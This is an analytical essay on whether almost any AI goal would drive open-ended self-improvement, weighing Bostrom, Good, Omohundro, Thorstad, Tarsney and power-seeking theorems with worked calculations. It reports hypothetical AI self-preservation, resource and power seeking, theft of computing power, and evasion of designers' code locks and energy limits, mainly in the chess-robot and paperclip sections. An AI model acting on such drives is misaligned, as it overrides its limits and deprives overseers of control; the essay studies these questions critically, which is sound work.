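# Whether Arbitrary AI Goals Lead to Open-Ended Self-Improvement and General Intelligence

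## The claim and the four steps it depends on

According to a long-running argument about artificial intelligence (AI), a machine with almost any goal would have reason to improve itself without limit, and would become generally intelligent in the process. The goal can be trivial. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagined machines whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible.

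In its strongest ordinary form, the argument is that a machine can get more of whatever it is after by becoming more capable, so it works on its own design. Each round of improvement makes it a better designer, which helps with the next round. The work draws on programming, physics, engineering and dealing with people, so a machine that began with one odd goal ends up capable in every field. If all of this is right, the choice of goal hardly affects the machine's final abilities, which would be much the same whether it set out to calculate pi or count sand.

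A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to a final goal, as when a traveller buys a ticket to reach a destination. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that systems with very different final goals will share certain instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and improving themselves. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many different domains, including unfamiliar ones. A narrow system can do only one kind of task, such as playing chess.

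A change is an improvement only by some test, called the improvement criterion. For a chess program, the criterion might be the share of games that a new version wins against the old one. The criterion is fixed if the program cannot alter it. Self-improvement is open-ended if it does not stop at a level set by the task. A program that learns noughts and crosses does not meet this definition, because it soon plays perfectly and cannot improve further by that criterion.

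The argument bundles together four claims, any of which could fail while the other three hold:

1. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to become more capable.
2. A system with that reason will act on it.
3. Improvement can continue without soon running into rising costs.
4. Getting better at one goal brings ability in many domains.

The philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument down in a similar way in *The Singularity* (2010). He found that runaway growth in machine intelligence would require an ability that amplifies itself, a correlation between that ability and others that people care about, and systems that actually use it. He thought the third was the most likely to be missing.

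### Having a reason and acting on it

In support of the first step, Bostrom argues that better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, which make any goal easier to reach. But he lists exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one whose extra intelligence would take up a lot of time or storage may prefer to have less. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom thinks the reason to improve is strongest for an agent with a fairly unbounded goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human's).

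*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives "almost any goal" a definite meaning. Tarsney represents an agent's final goals by a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much the agent values it. Tarsney then draws this function at random, without favouring any outcome in advance or ruling any function out. Something is a convergent instrumental goal, roughly, if an agent with these random goals is more likely than not to have reason to pursue it. A minority of goals can therefore be exceptions without refuting the thesis.

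An agent can have a good reason to do something and still not do it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence joins two claims with the word "implying". The first is that certain things would help to realise a wide range of goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Thorstad is writing about power over humanity, but an agent could also have a reason to improve itself and not act on it. The question of degree applies to self-improvement too, since an agent might improve itself a little and then get on with its work.

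A defender can reply that the bank example depends on the scruples, and that an agent that values only paperclips has no competing goal to hold it back. Tarsney's framework similarly assumes an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Such an agent always does what it has the strongest reason to do. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption, though, and doubts the common argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must end up behaving this way. The disagreement is then largely about what real AI systems are like, particularly whether they have a single overriding goal or many that check one another.

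### Good's argument and the price of the next improvement

The idea that improvements in machine intelligence would lead to further improvements comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966, usually dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

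*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives an earlier version with more of the reasoning. It proposed first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to match that of a baby. Matching the baby Newton would cost only a little more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good's guess for the date was 1978.

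In Good's argument, people ask the machine to design a better one, so it does not need a goal that gives it a reason to improve. The argument therefore bears on the third step but not the first two. Good recognized that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it better at finding further improvements. An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI ability driven by that process. Chalmers identifies the assumption that the argument for an explosion depends on most, which he calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before,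 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. If a 10% gain instead allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the process is still recursive self-improvement, but it isn't an explosion because the total levels off about 21% above where it started, even though the gains never stop.

(The percentages also depend on the yardstick. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. The argument is only interesting for measures that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.)

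There are reasons to expect diminishing returns. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The capacity of computer chips doubled regularly from 1971 to 2014, in line with Moore's law, while the productivity of the research behind them fell eighteen-fold.

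I find the chip example cuts both ways.

The doublings continued for four decades because companies spent more money and hired more researchers as each doubling got harder. Thorstad considers that growth in spending and staff unsustainable. A defender of the explosion can answer that AI systems would themselves supply the extra researchers. Chalmers argues that small differences in design ability, such as the difference between Alan Turing and an average person, can have large effects, and that faster hardware could partly offset diminishing returns.

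Speed is separate from intelligence. Cycle time is the time one round of improvement takes, from a change to a tested successor able to make the next change. Chalmers quotes a 1996 scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which machines take two years to double their own speed, then one year, then six months. The intervals never total more than four years, however many doublings there are. That limit holds only if every part of the cycle keeps getting faster, including any tests that have to run at the pace of the outside world.

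### From one goal to many abilities

A machine could improve quickly and indefinitely and still be good at only one thing. Chalmers treats it as an open question whether abilities are correlated, for example whether a machine that gets better at programming would also gain scientific or social ability. The link can be indirect, since a machine that is excellent at programming but poor at chemistry might still write a program that is good at chemistry.

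*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising a single reward could produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence. The proposal comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The paper's example is a squirrel that only needs to avoid hunger. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember where they are and mislead rivals about the locations. Many other rewards would require similar abilities, so the paper suggests that the path to general intelligence may depend little on which reward one picks.

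How broad a system's abilities become also depends a good deal on its environment, so knowing its goal is not enough to predict this. Silver and colleagues make their conjecture about rich environments, comparable to the natural world. They describe Go as a simple environment, in which maximising wins produced a variety of specialised abilities. A squirrel's memory of where it buried its food would be of no use in that environment.

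### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

Bostrom's paper is also the source of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, a usage that some critics dispute. A natural objection is that a machine intelligent enough to turn the world into paperclips would see that paperclips aren't worth it. Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at working out how to get paperclips yet lack whatever faculty would make it care about anything else.

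*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects this separation as highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns already reflects what it needs. This is a serious point about evolved minds, but Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are logically possible, and he adds in a footnote that it does not imply any particular combination is easy to build. Even if intelligence and values were linked in every animal that has ever lived, that would not make other combinations impossible.

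The four steps remain open questions whether the thesis is true or false. Even if a brilliant pi calculator could exist, a mediocre one might not benefit from becoming brilliant, or try to. It might also lack the resources for its next improvement, and skill with pi might not bring skill in chemistry. If the thesis is false, and every highly intelligent machine comes to value human welfare, such a machine could have just as much reason to improve itself, since ability is useful for promoting welfare too. The thesis only widens the range of goals for which the four steps need checking.

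### Two questions about arbitrary goals

People often confuse two questions here. The first is what a system that already reasons about the whole world would do with an arbitrary goal. The second is what kind of system results from optimising something for an arbitrary objective. Bostrom mainly addresses the first, and his central case is a superintelligence that reasons far better than any human. Silver and colleagues address the second. They start with a learner and a reward, and ask what abilities will emerge.

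The difference matters because optimising a thing for some purpose need not give it a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a bottle cap. Its designer searched for a shape that keeps water in, but the cap is not searching for anything. Some neural networks may be like the cap, while others may come to search for plans that score well by a standard of their own.

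Even then, that standard may not match the training objective, the quantity that the training process raises or lowers. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent learning to find its way through mazes. It scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes is red. An agent whose final goal is to reach doors will get a perfect score, and so will one whose final goal is to reach red things, so the training scores can't be used to tell which goal an agent has. But the two agents will head for different places in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors.

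*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the same can happen in systems that learn to predict the next word of a text, because a system's own objective only has to match the training objective on the training data. The developers' goal is distinct from both objectives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model trained to predict the next word when its developers want a helpful and accurate product.

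The four steps need different evidence depending on the starting point. If we start with a system that already reasons about the whole world, its breadth is given, and we need to know whether its goal gives it a reason to improve itself, whether it acts on that reason, and what it would have to give up to improve. If we start with a training process, we also need to explain why it would produce a system with that breadth, or with any final goal. Training could raise a program's chess score for years without producing a program that aims to improve itself.

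## Omohundro's chess robot: when a goal gives a reason to self-improve

The standard example of a machine with a harmless goal and a reason to improve itself is a chess-playing robot from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*. The paper circulated in 2007 and appeared in a conference volume in 2008. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The paper begins with the drive to self-improvement, followed by drives to protect the system's goals, protect the system itself and acquire resources. The example assumes that the robot can already reason about the world. It concerns what such a system would do with an arbitrary goal, and does not address how training might produce the robot.

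### From winning games to a full redesign

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro gives the robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot runs on computers, so more computing power would help it win. Money would also help, since it could buy chess books and hire tutors. The utility function doesn't penalize theft, so Omohundro expects the robot to consider breaking into computers and robbing banks.

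The robot can also make better use of the computing power it already has. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and a better search algorithm finds good moves with less computation. The robot has to discover a better algorithm only once but benefits in every later game, so it has a reason to look for one early. Omohundro applies the same reasoning to the robot's parts. If extra memory would help the robot win more games when used for openings than for endgames, the robot should move memory to openings until an extra unit would help equally in either.

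Omohundro (2008) argues that the robot will eventually want to redesign itself completely. He says systems will be highly motivated to look for such changes, mainly because the changes last. A better way of choosing moves helps the robot in every game it has left, not just the current one.

A bad change would last just as long. If the robot accidentally altered its own goal, it would spend the rest of its existence doing things that its present self regards as worthless. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, Omohundro therefore expects a system to study itself in detail before changing anything. (It may still have grounds to distrust the successor it designs.)

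The robot judges improvements by the expected number of wins, and it has a reason to keep that criterion fixed, because if it came to value draughts as well, it would play less chess. The robot will also have an internal counter that records its wins. If its goal were to make that number as large as possible, the easiest improvement would be to write in a larger number. Omohundro thinks this problem goes away if the goal refers to games in the world.

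### What the robot must already have

Omohundro assumes that the robot maximises expected utility or will eventually do so. He defends this with a theorem from economics, which says that an agent that does not behave like an expected-utility maximiser can lose resources for no benefit. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Markets and natural selection penalise only the mistakes that competitors are currently exploiting, but a machine that inspects its own design could look for every possible mistake and remove it in advance.

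So the robot can start out less than fully rational, as long as it is rational enough to see that fixing its mistakes would win more games. Omohundro expects people to build in that much rationality. In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), he argues that designers will have reasons to build systems that act approximately rationally.

Bostrom is more doubtful that the process ends in full rationality. Inconsistent beliefs can expose an agent to a set of bets that it is certain to lose overall, but an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by being inconsistent. It also saves the effort of checking its beliefs against one another. Omohundro allows for this with the proviso that removing irrationalities must not take too many resources. With that proviso, the argument implies that a system will fix the mistakes worth fixing,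 but not that it will become fully rational.

The robot also needs a model of itself that includes its own code as one of the things that affect how many games it wins, and it needs some way to change that code. Omohundro treats both requirements as obstacles that a capable system would overcome. A system that lacks a good self-model will try to build one. If its designers lock the code, it might write a separate program to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software and modify that. Omohundro considers it hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves.

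This answer assumes the program already has a lot of ability. To work around a lock, a program must somehow represent the lock, what lies behind it, and how getting through would change its own performance. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that the designers of a chess program define the space it searches, which consists of positions and legal moves, and that its goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power lets the program search more positions, but it will never plan to buy more computers, because no sequence of chess moves amounts to buying one.

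One possible reply is that designers could give a system a wider space to search. According to the post, this reply assumes what it is meant to prove, since a system with actions outside chess can obviously find strategies outside chess.

This is an accurate description of real chess programs, including AlphaZero. It doesn't refute Omohundro, because his robot is a different kind of machine, which knows about plugs, money and programmers. But Omohundro gives the robot this broad understanding at the outset, before it has improved anything. His example is therefore evidence that a system of that kind would have a reason to improve, but not that the goal of winning at chess would produce such a system.

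### When an upgrade pays

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and improving your algorithms would help you play better, then you should try to improve them. Omohundro adds that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with this kind of reasoning. The sentence doesn't account for what the robot gives up to improve, since it can't spend the same hour playing chess and studying compiler design.

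Bostrom does consider the tradeoffs, making exceptions for agents that have good advice or would have to give up too much to become more intelligent. Even when information takes no effort to get, it is useless to an agent that cares only about results unless it would change one of that agent's decisions. Bostrom applies similar conditions to technology, where an agent has to spend resources developing a new tool, learning to use it and fitting it in with the tools it has. An agent that cares much less about the distant future than about the present may decide against developing the tool.

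A small calculation shows how these conditions work. Suppose an agent has T days left and produces a fixed amount each day. It can stop work for c days to make an upgrade that raises its daily output by a fraction g. Without the upgrade, it works for T days at the old rate. With it, it works for T − c days at a rate 1 + g times as high. The upgrade therefore pays only if

(1 + g)(T − c) > T, which is the same as g > c/(T − c).

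Now suppose the robot wins 10 games a day and each upgrade takes 20 days. The first upgrade raises its daily wins by 50%, the second by 25%, and each later upgrade by half the percentage of the previous one.

| Upgrades made | Wins per day afterwards | Total wins with 100 days | Total wins with 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 15 | 1,200 | 14,700 |
| 2 | 18.75 | 1,125 | 18,000 |
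| 3 | 21.09 | 844 | 19,828 |
| 4 | 22.41 | 448 | 20,619 |
| 5 | 23.11 | 0 | 20,801 |
| 6 | 23.47 | not possible | 20,657 |

With 100 days, the robot should upgrade once. The first upgrade takes 20 days, so it must add more than 25% to be worthwhile, and it adds 50%. With 80 days left, the second would have to add more than 33%, but it adds only 25%. With 1,000 days, both upgrades are clearly worthwhile, and the robot should make five in total.

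A longer horizon therefore gives the robot a reason to improve more, but it isn't enough to make the improvement open-ended. With 10,000 days, the robot should stop after eight upgrades, only three more than with 1,000 days. However many upgrades it made, it would never reach 24 wins a day. But if the returns didn't shrink, and every 20-day upgrade added another 50%, a robot with 1,000 days should upgrade 47 times and play chess only in the last 60 days. If it also had no deadline, another upgrade would always look better than starting to play.

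An upgrade that might fail needs a larger gain to be worthwhile. If a failed upgrade leaves the robot no better and no worse, g has to be multiplied by the chance of success. The robot with 100 days should attempt its first upgrade only if it is more than 50% likely to work, whereas with 1,000 days a chance of about 4% is enough. A robot that could work on its design in the background while it kept playing would have a much smaller c, so even modest gains would be worth pursuing.

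The robot's daily wins also depend on more than its skill at chess. Once it wins every game it plays, it can win more only by playing more games. It might then run faster or make copies of itself, until it ran out of good opponents. After that, it would gain most from skill at finding people and persuading them to play. This gives some support to the idea that one goal can require many abilities, although the robot needs each new ability only after something else stops limiting its wins.

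The calculation also fits Bostrom's strongest case, an agent with an unbounded goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence. Its T is enormous because it could use its abilities until resources run out, and its g is enormous because a decisive lead might let it shape the future of the accessible universe. The chess robot has only a hundred days and the power from a wall socket, so its T and g are far smaller.

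### Thirty-two paperclips

Even if a large goal gives a robot a reason to improve itself endlessly, a small goal does not seem to. A robot whose only goal is to win 500 games in its 100 days can do so in 50 days without any upgrades.

Bostrom explains in a footnote why this may not work. He imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, an expected-utility maximiser can still use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, then check again in case it made a mistake. Each check brings much less benefit than the last, but the agent will keep checking, and acquiring resources for more checks, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. Bostrom is discussing resources, but the same reasoning applies to self-improvement, since sharper sensors and more reliable reasoning would also reduce the agent's doubt.

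The footnote depends on the extra effort having no relevant downside for the agent. Suppose the agent starts out 99% sure of success, and each check halves the remaining doubt. The first check adds half a percentage point to its confidence, the next a quarter, and so on. If the agent considers the effort of each check as bad as losing a hundredth of a percentage point of confidence, it will stop after six. So a limited goal can lead to limited behaviour if the agent gives even a little weight to avoiding effort.

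Defenders have two replies to this. The first is that someone has to set the right penalty for effort, including effort that the agent passes on to other machines. Omohundro warns that simple proposals for safe goals tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form. The second is that the effort required may fall. Bostrom argues that mature technology would make resources in space very easy to collect, so expansion could continue indefinitely even with steeply declining returns. The same would be true of upgrades if c shrank as quickly as g did.

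### How far scruples would hold the robot back

We can't predict from this arithmetic what an agent will do if it also has other goals. Showing that an upgrade would be useful establishes only what Thorstad calls Goal Realization (the upgrade would help), not Goal Pursuit (agents will pursue it). An argument that machines will disempower humanity also requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents will pursue something like power far enough to cause that outcome.

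Similarly, an agent can want an upgrade without wanting endless upgrades. In the 2008 lecture, Omohundro called self-improvement a kind of force of nature and mentioned that the human self-improvement industry was worth $8 billion. But people who buy a self-help book usually go back to their jobs afterwards rather than trying to improve themselves indefinitely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the corresponding point that a state may seek power without obliterating its competitors, perhaps because it places at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

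Thorstad's bank example applies only partly to self-improvement, however. An agent with the same scruples would have no obvious objection to finding a better search algorithm on its own computer, but its scruples would matter when the next upgrade required using someone else's hardware or getting around its designers' restrictions. So the objection is weak against modest self-improvement and much stronger against self-improvement in which the agent takes whatever it needs.

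Omohundro could accept most of this. The drives he describes are tendencies that other motives can counteract, which is why he recommends building systems with cooperative goals. An agent that declines to steal computing power because it respects property is therefore consistent with his view. He and Thorstad disagree about how likely advanced systems are to have such motives. Thorstad thinks it is likely, and reports that the language model GPT-4o, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up the research. This is evidence that the model interpreted the instruction sensibly, but what a system says in conversation is a limited guide to how it behaves when it can act.

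The word "drive" can mislead. Bostrom points out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though most have a good reason to. An instrumental goal lasts only as long as it is useful. If each upgrade takes 20 days and adds 50%, a chess robot with less than 60 days left has no reason to make another and would feel no urge to.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

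The chess robot is a single example, and a critic may suspect that Omohundro chose a convenient goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tries to prove something about most goals. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has a finite set of states, and the agent's action in each state determines, possibly with some randomness, which state comes next. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward, with later rewards possibly counting for less.

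In the paper's main illustration, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down, and it can never go back. Each room has two places. The agent can stay in either place on the right, but it must leave one of the places on the left after one turn. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward per step that an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each place has a random reward between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one random number. The power of the room on the right is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. The power of the room on the left is between these two values.

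The numbers depend on how the rewards are drawn, so the theorem covers all the ways of shuffling a given assignment of rewards among states. If one option leads to a set of futures that contains a copy of the futures available from another, the option with the larger set gives the agent at least as much power in most of the shuffled versions. Under some further conditions, choosing that option also tends to be optimal. For example, suppose a patient agent can end up in shutdown or in either of two places in a room, where it can stay in whichever place it likes. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them, and in four of those the best place is in the room.

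The theorem doesn't apply directly to self-improvement, because its agent already follows an optimal policy and so can't get any better at choosing. We could instead represent an upgrade as a state that gives access to more futures, such as one in which the robot has a faster computer. But an upgrade that uses up 20 of the robot's 100 days also removes some futures. The theorem supports upgrading only if the futures available through the upgrade include a match for every future available without it. Otherwise, the theorem doesn't settle whether to upgrade, and we have to compare what the robot would gain from the upgrade with what it would lose.

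Thorstad has a more general worry about counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A defender who accepts this must also accept that there is an easy way to make such agents harmless. A defender who replies that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same must accept that the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do. Counting the futures available after an upgrade has the same weakness, because the count depends on which differences the agent cares about.

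Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not the values it would have after a shuffle. If someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, it doesn't follow that they could easily have had those numbers the other way round. The defenders' best answer is that the shuffles are for cases in which we don't know the agent's goal, such as the future agents with unknown details that Turner and colleagues mention. The theorem's usefulness then depends on whether training is roughly as likely to produce one shuffled version of a goal as another. For the chess robot, whose goal we do know, shuffling adds nothing to the direct calculation.

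Later work dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that similar results hold for retargetable decision procedures, meaning that changing a setting, such as the utility function, can redirect them towards different outcomes. Any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes qualifies. This answers the objection that no real system is optimal, and it covers agents that still have something to learn. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained agents will tend to seek power for most reward functions, insofar as they optimise the reward function used to train them. The maze agent that heads for red things instead of doors does not meet that condition, even though its training scores are perfect.

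### Different goals, different upgrades

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory and also supposes that an agent's desires are random. Gallow finds that such an agent is more likely than chance to make choices that leave less to luck, keep its present desires, or give it more choices later. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper, reports no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include self-improvement.

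This is a setback for the claim that almost any goal favours self-improvement as such, but there are two possible responses. First, an upgrade will often leave less to luck or open up more choices, and Gallow did find biases towards options that do either. Second, ordinary goals have more structure than the random desires Gallow assumes, where how much an agent likes one possible world is unrelated to how much it likes another. A robot that is pleased with 1,000 wins will be more pleased with 1,001, so a tool that helps it in one situation is likely to help in many others.

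Tarsney reaches a more favourable result by treating each of an agent's options as a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. In the simplest of Tarsney's senses, an agent gains power if it keeps every option it had and acquires new ones. An agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely than not to choose the greater power. If the new options extend the old ones in every direction, as extra money or computing power might allow, the agent is practically certain to choose the greater power, and will even accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

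Tarsney counts cognitive improvements that let an agent extract more from the evidence it already has as a way of getting information. Free information never takes options away, because the agent can always ignore it and act as it would have done. This result is closely related to Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser. It strongly supports the first step of the argument when the upgrade requires no sacrifice. Once the robot has to give up 20 days of chess, it loses some of its options, and Tarsney acknowledges that real choices nearly always involve such trade-offs.

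Tarsney then proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one of them and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. If it considers three outcomes perfect and one worthless, it should rule out the worthless one, which raises its chance of a perfect outcome to 1, compared with 5/6 under the other option. But if it considers only one outcome good, it should raise the chance of that outcome to 1/2, since ruling out another would raise it only to 1/3.

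We can think of the two options as rival upgrades, one that makes an agent better at avoiding disasters and one that makes it better at hitting a target. Agents with different goals could all have a reason to improve and still choose different upgrades. That counts against the idea that a machine's goal would hardly affect its final abilities, at least while the machine has to choose between upgrades.

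The conflict matters less as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent close to that could both avoid disasters and reach its targets, so nearly any goal would give an agent reason to seek such power unless the downsides were very large or its prospects were already good. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many powerful agents, like the human one, where seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. A chess robot in that world might have good reason to make one upgrade and then go back to playing chess.

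## The paperclip maximiser: whether the argument assumes the intelligence it predicts

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. It is the standard example of a trivial goal with enormous consequences. In the usual story, it becomes superintelligent and turns the world, people included, into paperclips. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it has a reason to improve itself. But making paperclips takes very little intelligence, which raises the question of whether the goal could produce a general mind or would only direct one that already exists.

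*Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, defines the machine as one that takes whatever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. More exactly, its utility function counts the number of paperclips and how many seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. A bounded version only has to choose the better of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated.

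### What "maximise" leaves open

The blogger Alexander Kruel raised several objections to this story in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011) and *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012). One is that an instruction to maximise paperclips doesn't specify how quickly to do it, how economically, or by what means. A machine could comply by improving itself and taking over the universe, or in endless other ways. Kruel asks why an arbitrary mind wouldn't wait for paperclips to form by chance, and he sees nothing irrational in waiting. He also thinks the machine wouldn't mind being switched off unless someone had programmed it to mind.

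LessWrong's definition partly explains why a paperclip maximiser wouldn't just wait for paperclips to form by chance. A maximiser ranks outcomes, and waiting ranks very low. A factory that makes a million paperclips a year, each lasting a century, adds 100 million paperclip-years for every year it runs, while chance fluctuations add practically nothing. If the factory can run only for a limited time, each year lost to delay or shutdown loses another 100 million. So the machine has a reason to hurry and to stay on, even if nobody programmed either preference separately.

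This only works for that utility function, however, and Kruel is right that the English instruction could mean several things. A machine that tries to maximise its average output per hour of operation, for example, has no reason to resist being switched off, since hours when it is off don't count. Many of Kruel's more relaxed machines could exist, but they wouldn't be maximising the total number of paperclips.

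Kruel expects most machines with simple goals to do as little as possible. A commenter on Kruel's 2011 post replied that people build machines, such as those that trade shares or answer queries, to work fast, so it hardly matters what machines would do if nobody wanted them to hurry. That is probably true of commercial products. But those machines work fast because the people who build and buy them want speed, and an arbitrary goal would not make a machine hurry.

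*Why would an AI try to figure out its goals*, a discussion on the same forum, goes further by imagining a template for a self-improving maximiser with a blank utility function. The post predicts that this machine would do nothing. Strictly speaking, it would be indifferent, since it would value every outcome equally. The post then asks why the machine would do anything more ambitious if its goal were to calculate pi. A defender of the argument can answer that it needs no extra incentive, because a machine that prefers more digits already has a reason to find a faster method.

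A paperclip maximiser will choose to improve itself only if self-improvement is among the options it can consider. Suppose the controller of a stamping press adjusts speed and pressure to get as many paperclips as possible out of each coil of wire. Whenever it has worked out the results of two settings, it picks the better one, so it acts like a bounded maximiser. Rewriting its own software might double its output, but the controller will never choose to do that because it only compares settings of the press.

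Even a machine that considered rewriting itself might not improve itself very much. Another commenter pointed out that a paperclip maximiser would make itself only as intelligent as it thought best for making paperclips. This is close to Bostrom's conditions for when more intelligence is worth having. Kruel adds that the machine might do better to put its resources into more efficient sensors.

### Measuring improvement in paperclips

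Kruel also argues that complex goals need detailed specifications, because a machine that improves itself needs a way to measure its success. He considers making paperclips a much more complex goal than computing digits of pi. The goal's specification would need to cover, for example, whether a paperclip counts if it is too small to hold paper, or if it has the right shape but is made of ice.

A vague specification wouldn't necessarily stop the machine from improving, though. Suppose it counts anything that a certain camera system recognises as a paperclip. Photographs of paperclips might then count, which its designers wouldn't want, but the machine would still have a definite criterion for improvement. Kruel's point therefore gives good reason to doubt that the machine would make what its designers wanted, but less reason to doubt that it would improve at making something.

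Kruel's argument about measurement is stronger. A program that calculates pi can time two algorithms and keep the faster one. A paperclip maximiser has to decide whether to change its own reasoning before it can count all the paperclips that would result. It therefore has to predict the change's real-world effects, which Kruel thinks would take an impossible amount of computation.

A defender can reply that the machine needs only a rough estimate of whether an upgrade would lead to more paperclips. A company can tell that its old computer is too slow without knowing exactly how much profit a new one will bring in. This seems right, but the company can make that judgement because it already understands its business. The paperclip maximiser would similarly need to know a fair amount about steel, factories, people and its own workings before it could make its estimate.

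### Designers who forget the limits

Kruel finds it odd that designers could have the skill to build a machine that could take over the universe but fail to limit the time, space and energy it uses. He imagines Apple building a machine to answer questions. If someone asked it what 1 + 1 is, it wouldn't use up all its resources looking for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, because Apple would want it to answer other customers too. Kruel thinks a sensible machine would quickly find answers that are probably within 2–3% of the best possible.

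Some limits would prevent open-ended improvement but might still give a machine a reason to become more efficient up to a point. Suppose a machine may use 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity in total, and each paperclip takes 0.01 kilowatt-hours. Without any redesign, it can make 100,000 paperclips. If each redesign uses 300 kilowatt-hours and halves the electricity needed per clip, the machine can make 140,000 after one redesign and 160,000 after two. A third would leave enough electricity for only 80,000, so the machine should stop at two.

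The example assumes that the limit covers everything done on the machine's behalf. Omohundro argues that even a system with a built-in "revulsion" to changing its own code would look for ways to get the benefits without triggering it, such as building other systems. If the energy limit covered only the machine's own electricity supply, the machine could have a computer elsewhere do the redesign.

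A better way to set the limit is to make it part of the goal. If paperclips made after the first 1,000 kilowatt-hours are worth nothing to the machine, it gains nothing by getting around the limit. One commenter asked Kruel what would happen if the AI changed some of its parameters. With the limit in its goal, the AI would have no reason to remove the limit, since it would judge the change by its current goal. The designers would still have to define which electricity counts, and a gap in the definition would bring back Omohundro's problem.

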